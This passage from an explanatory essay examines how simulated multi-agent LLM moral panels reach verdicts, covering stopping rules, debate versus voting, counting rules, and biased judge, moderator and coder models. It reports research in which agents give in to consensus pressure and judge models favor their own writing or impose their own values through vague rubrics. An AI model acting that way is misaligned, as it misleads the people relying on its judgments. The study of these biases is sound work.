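A debate that stops only when the agents agree needs a round limit and a rule for settling the verdict if they reach it without agreeing. In the voting debates of Kaesberg and colleagues, the agents discussed a question for three rounds and then voted. After a tie, they talked for another round and voted again. If they still had no decision at the round limit, the software returned the first agent's answer. This seldom happened when each agent had one vote. But when agents could approve as many answers as they liked, 59% of the MMLU discussions ended without a decision, because the agents tended to approve every answer.

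If agents fail to agree before the limit, defaulting to the first agent's answer is arbitrary but harmless on a factual test, where that answer is about as likely to be right as any other agent's. On a moral panel, the same rule favors the first agent's view. If the verdict requires unanimity and the first agent is a deontologist who never concedes, the deontologist's view becomes the verdict whether or not the others agree. A hospital could instead keep its existing policy when the panel fails to agree, as many human institutions do. That is easier to justify, but it favors whoever benefits from the existing policy.

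*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to agree unanimously to end a debate early, but relaxes this to a supermajority when the debate reaches its limit. A minority can therefore prolong the debate but not block the result.

The software can also report that there is no consensus. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) does this with a stopping rule based on Abraham Wald's statistical test. After each round, a judge model scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. The software divides the probability of that score in a debate that has converged by its probability in one that has not, takes the logarithm, and adds the result to a running total. It declares consensus when the total reaches 2.94 and no consensus when it falls to −2.94, limits chosen to keep each kind of error at about 5%. In Morandi's example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71, which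 is enough to declare consensus at once, and a score of 0.20 adds −3.93, which is enough to declare no consensus. By the same formula, a score of 0.6 adds only about 0.9, so the agents would need four such rounds to reach consensus.

Morandi tested the rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the debaters. On school mathematics, it stopped debates after an average of 1.01 rounds, and 97.0% of answers were correct, compared with 99.0% after five fixed rounds. On MMLU, debates ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions. Morandi had used an answer key to learn which scores accompany correct answers, but on MMLU the judge's scores averaged 0.95 for wrong answers and 0.93 for right ones, so the rule almost never had enough evidence to stop.

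A moral panel has no known correct answers against which to calibrate the rule. The designer could instead calibrate it on debates that clearly ended in agreement or disagreement, an option Morandi also describes, but the rule would then detect agreement regardless of what had produced it.

### Does another round help?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers. Each debate also ended in a majority vote. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven tests, mostly of mathematics, knowledge and common sense.

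| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Three rounds of debate | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Two rounds of debate beat a single agent, but voting without debate did better still, and further rounds lowered the scores.

Qwen's result depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Without that test, the vote averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%, while for Llama the vote still leads by about 2.5 points. The results also depend on how the software extracts answers. On school mathematics, voting beat two rounds of debate by 94.0% to 88.7% when agents had to mark their final answers in a fixed format, but debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0% with an extraction method from earlier research.

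To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model each agent as a set of weights, one for each option. An agent with a weight of 3 on option A and 2 on option B has a belief of 3/5 in A. Before answering, it draws a set of probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution centred on its beliefs, then draws its answer from those probabilities. On average, it answers A 60% of the time. After each round, it adds 1 to an option's weight for every agent that chose that option, including itself.

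Suppose all five agents start with these weights. Each expects to see three answers for A and two for B, which would change its weights to 6 and 4 and leave its belief at 0.6. If four agents happen to choose A, the belief rises to 0.7, and if only two do, it falls to 0.5. In general, let *p* be an agent's belief in A, *S* its total weight and *N* the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads have an average belief of *p* as well, its expected belief after the round is

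(*pS* + *pN*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Individual debates can still end far from where they began, but the movements cancel out on average.

The proof assumes symmetry, meaning that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another or when an agent reads only its own answers. The model also makes the less visible assumption that agents count answers and ignore reasons. Because it leaves arguments out, it can't show that they have no effect.

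Choi and colleagues apply the result to the correct answer, but the proof doesn't depend on correctness. The same calculation applies to an option such as a ventilator lottery, so it gives a useful baseline for moral panels, in which debate should favor no option on average unless there is some asymmetry. Real agents don't always behave this way. Over five rounds of formal logic, the average accuracy of individual Qwen agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. In the Korean policy debates, most evenly split rooms shifted heavily to one side even when each agent read only its own messages, a condition in which the model predicts no average movement.

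### How a neutral debate can overturn a majority

Even when debate favors neither side, the stopping rule affects who wins. Suppose three of five agents support A and two support B. An immediate majority vote would always choose A. Now suppose the agents instead debate until all five agree, and in each round every agent chooses A with a probability equal to A's current share of the panel. A's expected share stays at 60%, and its final share must be either 100% or zero, so A wins 60% of the time.

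| When the panel decides | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 100% |
| Majority vote after one round | 68% |
| Majority vote after two rounds | 64% |
| As soon as four agents agree | 64% |
| As soon as all five agree | 60% |

Under a unanimity rule, the original minority in this example wins two runs out of five, even though no agent has learned anything. The transcript of such a run would look as if the panel had worked through its differences.

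Few designers who choose unanimity intend it to work as a lottery, although one could defend it as a fair one because each side's chance of winning is proportional to its support. Anyone who wants a lottery can draw a ballot at random without holding a debate.

Voting without debate has the opposite effect and magnifies small leanings. If each agent independently chooses A with a probability of 60%, the majority chooses A in 68% of runs with a panel of five and in about 85% with a panel of 25. This is why voting works on factual questions when agents are most likely to choose the right answer, but on a moral question it can turn a base model's mild preference into a verdict that looks dependable.

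### Giving the debate a direction

Several papers from 2026 break the symmetry so that debate can improve on a vote. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a private critique. After reading the others, an agent also adds weight according to its own assessment of the answers. Its expected belief in an option becomes

*p* + *δ* / (*S* + *C*)

where *C* is the total weight it adds in the round and *δ* is the extra weight its critique gives the option, beyond what its current belief would give. Take an agent with a total weight of 5 and a belief of 0.6 in A, which adds one unit for each of five answers and one for its critique. If the critique puts 0.9 of its unit on A, *δ* is 0.3 and the expected belief rises by 0.3/11, or about 0.027. With the same *δ* in the next round, it rises by only 0.3/17, or 0.018, because the agent has accumulated more weight. Meanwhile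 the agents read increasingly similar material, so their answers become more correlated and the final vote corrects fewer errors. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve early and then stall or decline.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) make one agent the leader. It answers alone and consults other agents, one at a time, only if the probabilities of its words suggest uncertainty. The paper also describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues (2025), in which debate can beat voting if at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the correct underlying idea better than it fits any other idea. The two theories are compatible, because such an answer gives the debate a direction that the symmetrical model lacks.

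Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, train agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take one another's confidence into account. Beliefs can then drift towards the correct answer, provided that confidence correlates with correctness. The researchers also start debates with a more varied set of answers. This makes it more likely that an agent proposes the right answer, but it doesn't bias later updates towards or away from that answer.

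These methods improve accuracy only if the asymmetry favors correct answers, and the first and third rely on answer keys for training. On a moral question, a private critique would push the panel towards whatever the base model tends to accept. Weighting votes by confidence would favor personas that express certainty. If three consequentialists support A with a confidence of 5 each and two deontologists support B with 9 each, B wins 18 to 15. The deontologists may be more confident only because their prompts describe absolute duties.

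### Consensus or voting?

Kaesberg and colleagues also compared their three consensus thresholds with four voting rules. With Llama 3 8B, consensus did better on knowledge questions by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and voting did better on reasoning questions by an average of 13.2. Voting's lead on reasoning came almost entirely from murder mysteries (26.4 points) and reading comprehension (13.1 points). It led by only 0.2 points on questions that require several steps of reasoning. With the larger Llama 3 70B, which followed the instructions for the mysteries more reliably, voting did slightly worse than consensus on the mysteries (59.6% against 60.9%) but still led on reading comprehension.

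The voting panels also talked for longer, with at least three rounds compared with an average of 1.42 for the consensus panels. Some of the difference in their results may therefore come from the length of the discussion rather than the decision rule. In a separate test, more rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues found that whether consensus or voting works better depends on the model. Their agents judged whether statements followed from articles of Japanese law. With Qwen3-30B, consensus was right 88.5% of the time and voting 84.8%, but with Qwen3-8B, voting was right 89.4% of the time and consensus 87.2%. The researchers suggest that pressure to agree leads larger models to find errors, while smaller ones accept the first plausible argument. Law is closer to ethics than arithmetic is, but these legal questions had official answers. Without such answers,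 the designer of a moral panel couldn't easily tell whether agents had corrected an error or given in.

### What happens to a moral minority?

On a human jury, a unanimity rule lets one dissenter block the verdict, but this protects dissenters only if they are willing to hold out. Language models often give in, especially when the prompt stresses consensus, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen found. A unanimity rule may therefore produce a record with no dissent in cases where a majority vote would have recorded some votes against.

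Agreement can also discourage later objections. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents to review a finished panel's answer, the agents challenged it less often if they could read the discussion behind it, and 60% less often on the multi-step reasoning questions. The discussion may have contained good reasons for the answer, but challenges rarely improved the answers with or without it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents were right to defer.

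Some methods that raise accuracy would put a minority at a greater disadvantage. Choi and colleagues tested a variant in which any agent that agreed with the majority in the previous round keeps its answer, and only the others reconsider. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds by more than four points. Under this rule, the majority on a moral panel would never have to respond to an objection.

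The case for seeking consensus is that it gives the majority a reason to accommodate the minority. If a disability-rights advocate objects to ranking patients by prognosis, the others might add an exception that everyone can accept. This works only if the agents can amend the options, which ADEPT's ballot did not allow. Human groups have had mixed results too. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* describes a study of a citizens' task force on public housing. After a year of deciding by consensus, some members were unhappy with the outcome. The next year, they were more comfortable voting with a two-thirds threshold, but strategic absences disrupted the votes.

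A minority view on a moral panel may also represent people whom the decision would harm. If the advocate concedes, disabled patients still face the same risk, but the panel no longer mentions it. Having every agent write an answer before reading the others is a partial remedy. This raised accuracy by 3.3 points in experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, and by 7.4 when agents then exchanged only their solutions, without discussion. The initial answers also record each persona's view before the others could press it to agree.

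### Nine rankings, three winners

Once the debate is over, the counting rule can still decide the result. Suppose nine agents rank reallocation (A), a weighted lottery (B) and no withdrawal (C):

- Four agents rank them A, B, C.
- Three agents rank them C, B, A.
- Two agents rank them B, C, A.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices) | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Instant runoff | B goes out first and its two ballots pass to C, which beats A by 5 to 4 | C |
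| Borda (2 points for first place, 1 for second) | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
| Pairwise majority | B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3 | B |

Each rule has a reasonable defense. Plurality is simple and requires only each agent's favorite, but here it picks the option that five of the nine agents rank last. Instant runoff ensures that the winner beats the other finalist, but it eliminates the lottery, which would have beaten either opponent head to head. Pairwise majority selects the lottery, but with other rankings it can fail to produce a winner.

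The Borda count favors broadly acceptable options, sometimes over the one a majority prefers. If five agents rank the options A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A, then B wins by 13 points to 10, although most agents rank A first. An option's score also depends on which other options are listed. Kaesberg and colleagues used a rule of this kind for their ranked votes, adding up each answer's positions.

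When a voting rule uses more than rankings, the personas' style of voting can also affect the result. Under approval voting, the nine agents would choose A if each approved only its favorite and B if each approved its top two. Under cumulative voting, where each agent divides a fixed number of points among the options, an absolutist persona may put all its points on one option while a pluralist spreads them. The absolutist's favorite then gets more points from the absolutist than the pluralist's favorite gets from the pluralist, even if both personas prefer their first choices equally strongly.

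### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

A panel can also vote on the premises of an argument and derive the verdict from them. Suppose three agents agree that the hospital should allow reallocation only if two premises are true: withdrawing a ventilator is morally no worse than withholding one, and reallocation would save more lives.

| Agent | Withdrawing is no worse | It saves more lives | Allow reallocation? |
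|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intensive-care nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Deontologist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The panel will find that the hospital should allow reallocation if the agents vote on the premises, but not if they vote on the conclusion.

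The conflict between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion grows with the number of premises. If 70% of a large panel accepts each of three premises, and agents accept or reject them independently, only about 34% accept all three. A designer could therefore steer the panel toward reallocation by having it vote on the premises, or away from reallocation by adding another premise and having it vote on the conclusion.

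Voting on premises gives the hospital reasons that it can explain to patients and that later panels can apply to new cases. But it can impose a policy that most agents reject, and it relies heavily on the agents' stated reasons, which may be justifications they produced after choosing. Voting on the conclusion avoids both problems, but it may leave the panel with no shared rationale. A summary of the reasons most agents accepted could then support the opposite of the verdict, as it would in this example.

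### One verdict or all the positions?

A designer could avoid some of these choices by reporting every agent's final position. On Zohny's two panels, the weighted lottery won by the same margin, but the main alternative changed from reallocation to no withdrawal. A hospital that saw only the winning option would not learn this. Reporting all positions also removes the need for a fallback when agents disagree and lets readers check whether another counting rule would change the result.

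The report has to include full rankings to serve this purpose. In the nine-agent example, a chart of first choices would make the lottery look like the weakest option because only two agents rank it first, although a majority prefers it to each of the others.

There are good arguments for a single verdict, though. The hospital has to adopt one policy, and if the panel doesn't choose it, an administrator can pick the counting rule that gives the answer they prefer. Percentages can also mislead. "Two thirds of the panel favored a lottery" sounds like a poll result, but the designer chose how many seats each view received, and six personas on one base model are not a sample of any population. Positions after a long debate may also understate the initial disagreement.

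A designer can limit the first problem by choosing the counting rule before the debate and publishing the rankings with the verdict. The hospital then gets a decision, and anyone who doubts it can recount the ballots.

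## How much power do judge and moderator models have?

A judge model reads the debate and names a winner. There are no votes to recount, so the only way to check the decision is to have someone else read the debate. Using a judge can work well on questions with known answers. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, judges and votes both did better than consensus on logic tasks.

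Designers and researchers also give extra models tasks other than picking the winner. None of the five tasks below gives the model a vote.

| Task | Example | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the winner | Claude 3.5 Haiku in the debates by Carro and colleagues | The judge decides which considerations count and how much |
| Moderating | The moderator in *Narration-of-Thought* | The moderator writes the compromise that the agents can only accept or reject |
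| Deciding whether the agents agree | The agreement scores in Morandi's stopping rule | A generous score ends the debate before a late objection |
| Summarising | ADEPT's one-page summary | The summary can omit the runner-up or the reasons for dissent |
| Coding the transcript for researchers | The value labels used by Sachdeva and van Nuenen | The coder determines which moral values the study finds |

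A judge can affect a debate before it starts. Carro and colleagues' debaters chose sides to suit the judge described in their prompt, but rarely abandoned their own stance when the prompt didn't describe the judge.

### Judging questions that divide people

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested whether models stay neutral on questions without a consensus. Their questions include 43 moral dilemmas on which no answer had the support of more than 70% of the people asked. Five models answered the questions directly and also judged opposing answers written by copies of themselves. As judges, they compared two short answers side by side, scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, or judged a three-round debate. The table shows the percentage of the time each model gave a neutral answer or a tie on the moral dilemmas.

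| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two answers | Scoring answers separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.5 | 3.1 | 59.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5 | 0.8 | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 3.1 | 31.8 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.1 | 14.0 | 20.9 | 18.6 |

Every model took sides more often as a debate judge than when it answered directly, so a designer can't assume that a model with balanced answers will be a balanced judge. The judging format also matters. Haiku almost never called a debate a tie, but when it scored opposing answers, it gave them equal scores in 60% of cases. The neutrality of direct answers also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o's share of neutral answers fell from 84% to 30% when the prompt no longer offered a neutral option.

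The researchers then had each model judge debates between other models. The share of ties depended mostly on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of who is arguing, but the share of ties could stay the same even if different debaters changed which side won.

The winning side was also fairly consistent in Carro and colleagues' debates. Haiku chose the same side about 85% of the time, compared with about 58% for a judge choosing at random. But some positions are easier to defend, so a cleaner test would give the same moral debates to judges with opposite default stances and record which side wins.

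Radharapu and colleagues also noticed that their judges often reasoned in utilitarian terms about moral dilemmas, for instance by giving priority to saving more lives. Such a judge could consistently favor reallocation over a ventilator lottery. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so a designer would need to check whether a current judge has the same tendency.

### Judges that favor their own writing

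A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or it may have written the best answer. To separate these explanations, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight unlabelled answers. The measure of bias was the difference between the place an answer received from the model that wrote it and the average place it received from the other seven. For example, if the others put an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it puts it third, the bias is two places.

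All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Average place from all judges | Places gained from its own judge | Own score minus others' scores (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. Raw scores alone are therefore a poor test of bias, because a judge that gives low scores can still favor its own answers. The average bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged conversations between a doctor and a patient, which look more like a debate transcript.

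The preference also extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older open model families compare answers written by other models. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Related judges also assigned each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this predictability reduced the link between family and support by 61%, which suggests that judges partly reward familiar writing. Familiarity may not fully explain the preference, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted among very predictable texts on two benchmarks and was stronger when a judge recognised a text as its own.

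None of these experiments used moral debates, but they suggest that when personas run on different base models, self-preference could favor the one that shares the judge's model. A Kantian, for example, might win more often because a GPT model wrote its speeches and another GPT model judged them. If one base model writes every speech and also judges the debate, self-preference gives no persona an obvious advantage.

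### Position and length

The order of the answers can also affect a judge's verdict. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Random inconsistency can't explain rates this high. If a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* regardless of order, two verdicts will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%.

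Stronger judges are less sensitive to order. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that the smallest of eight judges reversed 32.0% of its verdicts, while one of the strongest, MiniMax-M2.7, still reversed 14.7%. Judges also differ in which position they favor. Awuni and colleagues' judges usually chose the first answer, whereas Carro and colleagues' judge tended to favor the second debater, who had the last word.

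Most judge models choose longer answers more often than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators in seven languages and found this pattern in ten of the judges. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so Yang and colleagues tested judges on answers padded with harmless filler text. Their measure of bias toward the padded answer was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. On a moral panel, a preference for length could favor a pluralist who discusses every consideration over an absolutist who states a rule in two sentences.

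### Models that code the debate for researchers

A model that codes the speeches can change what researchers conclude about a debate, though it can't change the verdict. In the Korean policy debates by Jang and colleagues, GPT-6-sol gave its own agents' justifications an average score of 2.75 out of 3, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.95 for the same 630 speeches.

The gap of 0.80 may reflect self-preference or general leniency. GPT-6-sol didn't score debates written by other models, so the comparison can't distinguish the two. Human coders don't offer a firm standard either, since the two researchers who scored a sample by hand averaged 1.36 and 2.39, a wider gap.

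The choice of coder also changed the apparent trend in respect. Between the first and last rounds, the two outside models' scores fell slightly, from 1.25 to 1.20 out of 2, while GPT-6-sol's rose from 1.43 to 1.50. These changes are small, but researchers using different coders could reach opposite conclusions about whether debate makes agents more respectful.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign value labels from a list of 48. To check the labels, they measured the overlap between two coders by dividing the number of values both chose by the number at least one chose. Two lists of five values overlap by 0.43 (3/7) if they share three values and by 0.67 (4/6) if they share four. Gemini's overlap was 0.53 with a human coder, 0.55 with GPT-5, 0.53 with Kimi K2.5 and only 0.64 with itself on repeated attempts.

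These numbers limit what the labels can show about the debaters. When two debaters agreed on a verdict, their values overlapped by roughly 0.4 to 0.5. That is only slightly below the overlap between two coders labeling the *same* speech, so the debaters' values may be more alike than the figure suggests. The increase in overlap as debaters reach agreement is better evidence, because the coder's inconsistency affects both measurements. But the increase would still be misleading if the coder tends to assign similar values to speeches with the same verdict.

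Samway and colleagues report a more reassuring figure. Their coder, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons models gave in the self-driving car dilemmas and scored 0.82 against human labels. But this is an F1 score, which gives higher numbers than the overlap measure. For a single pair of lists with overlap *J*,

F1 = 2*J* / (1 + *J*)

An overlap of 0.53 thus corresponds to an F1 score of about 0.69. The remaining difference may come from the categories. Samway and colleagues used 16 fairly concrete reasons, such as saving the larger number of lives, which are probably easier to identify than 48 broad values.

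### The Habermas Machine

A mediator writes the proposal that a group might agree on. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). It mediates between people rather than simulated agents. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several candidate group statements. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates. The software combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and shows the group the winning statement. Participants can then criticise the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

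The designers' choices affect the outcome at every step. A position that the first model never drafts can't win, and a different voting rule may select a different statement from the same rankings. Errors in predicting participants' preferences are most likely to change the result when the group is closely divided. Suppose three of five participants prefer statement A to statement B, and the model predicts each person's preference correctly 80% of the time. The predicted majority will match the real one in only about 65% of cases. If all five prefer A, it will match in about 94%.

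Aiming for common ground is also a design choice. Everyone on Zohny's ventilator panel could accept that "doctors should allocate ventilators fairly", but a hospital couldn't use that statement to decide who gets one. A mediator that selects statements for broad acceptance may favor vague ones and hide the disagreement that the hospital needs to settle.

Human participants can at least reject a statement that misrepresents them. In a simulated version, one base model could draft the statements, predict the rankings and write the agents' criticisms. If its drafts failed to account for an objection, the agents' criticisms might well omit it too.

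### One transcript, two verdicts

A judge's instructions can decide a debate even if its biases don't. In an invented debate about withdrawing ventilators, a deontologist argues that doctors may never take a ventilator from a patient who still benefits from it, even when its opponent describes a case in which three waiting patients would die. The consequentialist supports reallocation because it would save more lives. When the deontologist asks about people who already use a ventilator at home, the consequentialist exempts them but can't explain how its principle allows this.

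Two judges can agree on everything that happened in a debate and still name different winners because their instructions differ. For example, one judge is told to reward consistency and scores the deontologist 9 out of 10 and the consequentialist 6. Another, told to reward concern for patients' welfare, scores them 4 and 8.

A designer who wants both qualities has to decide how much each one counts. If consistency has weight *w* and welfare has weight 1 − *w*, the deontologist scores 4 + 5*w* and the consequentialist scores 8 − 2*w*. The deontologist wins if *w* is above 4/7 (about 0.57). With equal weights, the consequentialist wins 7 to 6.5.

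Many designers would ask for "the better argument", which leaves the judge model to decide how much weight each consideration gets. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) calls a related problem "normative smuggling". When a rubric is vague, the model has to choose one interpretation, and a judgment that reflects the model's own values can then appear to follow directly from the rubric.

Legal examiners face the same difficulty. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay from the Thai bar exam that three people and three models marked. All six noticed the same missing citation but disagreed about which band of the marking scheme fitted the answer. One examiner read the scheme strictly, two read it generously, and the models were in between. The regulations didn't settle which reading was right, so the models' apparent accuracy would have depended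 on which examiner's marks were treated as correct.

More precise instructions can make judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges changed their standards from one pair of answers to the next, but did so much less after writing a single rubric for each question. A rubric makes the standard explicit and stable, but it did little to reduce self-preference in the medical study, where judges favored their own answers by 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one.

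Rewording the instructions affects some judges more than others. In experiments on programming problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removed the parts of the prompt that told the judge to be skeptical. This raised a smaller judge's accuracy score by about 0.08 with a single speaker but hardly changed its results for debates. A larger judge's results barely changed in either case.

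### What the remedies can fix

A panel of judges corrects one judge's bias less than its size suggests. Yang and colleagues found that five votes from the same small judge raised accuracy on one test from 46.3% to only 48.2%, because the judge tended to repeat its errors. Mixing judges didn't guarantee a gain either. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, a majority vote of the five best judges agreed with people slightly less than the best single judge did. The choice of judges also affects results. Awuni and colleagues calculated that changing the mix of model families would alter 18.5% of outcomes.

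The designer can't identify the best judge of a moral question by its accuracy, so a panel is still a useful safeguard against one eccentric model. The panel works best if its judges have different default stances on the question. The hospital would also learn from a 3–2 decision that the verdict depends on which models are judging.

Hiding the speakers' identities is easy, but it doesn't remove a preference for familiar writing. Ansari and colleagues even found slightly less self-preference when the judges could see which model had written each answer (1.15 places) than when they couldn't (1.24). In a moral debate, the designer can replace "Deontologist" with "Speaker A", but the speeches will usually reveal the theory.

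Swapping the order of the speeches is more effective. Usually the judge reads both versions, and the debate counts as a tie if the judge names different winners. This cancels a preference for the first or second speech, but it also discards any real preference the judge had in those debates. If a judge reverses half its verdicts when the order changes, half the debates end in ties. Swapping also works only when the debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously. If the second speaker replied to the first, reversing the text makes the exchange incoherent, and the designer has to rerun the debate with the other speaker first.

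Human spot checks can catch clear mistakes, such as a summary that gives the wrong vote or a judge that confuses the speakers, and can also reveal problems in the software. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer. The researchers hadn't saved the original outputs, so they couldn't tell how much this had affected the results. But even if reviewers find no errors in 50 randomly chosen debates, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

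People often disagree about which side argued better. Awuni and colleagues' two human annotators agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons, and the comparisons weren't even about moral questions. Reading a judge model's explanation doesn't replace a second opinion, because Mikhailov and colleagues found that judge models can give explanations that fit their verdicts even when people disagree with the verdicts.

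The designer can also count the agents' votes instead of using a judge. This removes the judge's biases and makes the result easy to check, but it gives more power to whoever allocated the seats. The hospital will probably still want a summary. A person could write it, or the agents could each submit a final statement, all of the same length, and the software would print each one unchanged beside that agent's vote.

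## When does dependence on the setup discredit a verdict?

A simulated panel's verdict can change with its seats, wording, speaking order, stopping rule, voting rule, judge and base model, but that alone is no reason to dismiss it. A hospital's human ethics committee might also decide differently if a lawyer joined it or the chair called on someone else first. A panel that kept its verdict whatever objections it heard would be worse. Whether this sensitivity is a defect depends on which choices change the verdict and what the hospital wants the verdict for.

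### Substantive and incidental choices

A design choice is substantive if it changes which considerations or interests the panel represents, and incidental if it has no moral content. One test is whether someone defending the verdict could cite the choice as a reason. For example, a doctor could tell a family that the panel chose a ventilator lottery because a lawyer warned that withdrawing ventilators might be illegal, but could hardly tell them it did so because the lottery's supporter spoke first.

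Some choices only partly pass this test. Adding a care ethicist seems substantive because care ethics draws attention to relationships that other theories may neglect, but it also lengthens the debate and changes the speaking order. Suppose the lottery wins 40% of runs without a care ethicist and 70% with a non-voting one. If it also wins 60% when the extra speaker only repeats points already made, most of the increase does not come from care ethics. The labels therefore apply better to each way a choice affects the verdict than to the choice as a whole.

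The difference between five rounds of debate and six is usually incidental. The number of rounds matters if the debate stops before anyone can answer a serious objection, because the verdict then leaves out a reply that the panel would otherwise have heard. A designer can defend a rule that gives every objection one reply, but would find it harder to defend stopping after three rounds just because that is the software's default.

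The base model is the hardest case. A hospital that picks a model for its price isn't making a moral choice, but the model supplies both knowledge and default values to every seat on the panel. If one model's output includes a point of disability law that another's omits, the difference is substantive. The designer can test whether that point explains the different verdicts by adding it to the second model's prompt. If the second panel then reaches the first panel's verdict, the disagreement probably came from a difference in knowledge. If the verdicts still differ, default values are a more likely cause.

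A human committee member's upbringing shapes their judgment, but it isn't incidental, because the member is there to give their own view. The designer of a simulated panel tells readers that the seats represent Kantian ethics, care ethics and so on, so a model default that affects all the votes acts like an unlisted member. The default would be substantive only if the hospital had asked for the model's own opinion.

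### People are sensitive to incidental choices too

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether the order of questions changes moral judgments. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In another, someone pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar to save the five. Among all participants, 24% rated the two acts as morally equal when they saw the switch first, and 45% did when they saw the push first. The order effects were about as large among the philosophers, who might seem the least likely to show them, as among the other participants.

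Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a program that would certainly save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save all or none of them. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many would die, but only 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of how many would be saved. These effects were not detectably smaller among participants with specialist knowledge or a previously stable opinion, or among those who had to pause for 15 seconds and were told to consider other ways of describing the case.

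A later experiment had slightly more favorable results for the experts. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) discusses a large online study of how irrelevant factors influence moral philosophers' intuitions. The study tested five known biases and found that some affected even expert ethicists, though the ethicists had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

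How a question is asked can also reverse a moral ranking. In *Moral preference reversals*, participants judged directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few when they rated the acts separately, but the ranking reversed when they compared the acts side by side. A designer who asks agents to score ventilator rules one at a time might likewise get a different winner from one who asks them to compare the rules.

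People also change their answers when nothing in the setup changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. They found that 49% of the ratings changed and 14% moved to the opposite side of the scale. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from participants who reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing the cases, which could be a good reason to change. So people aren't obviously steadier than language models, although the two have been tested on different questions.

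### Do order effects undermine moral judgments?

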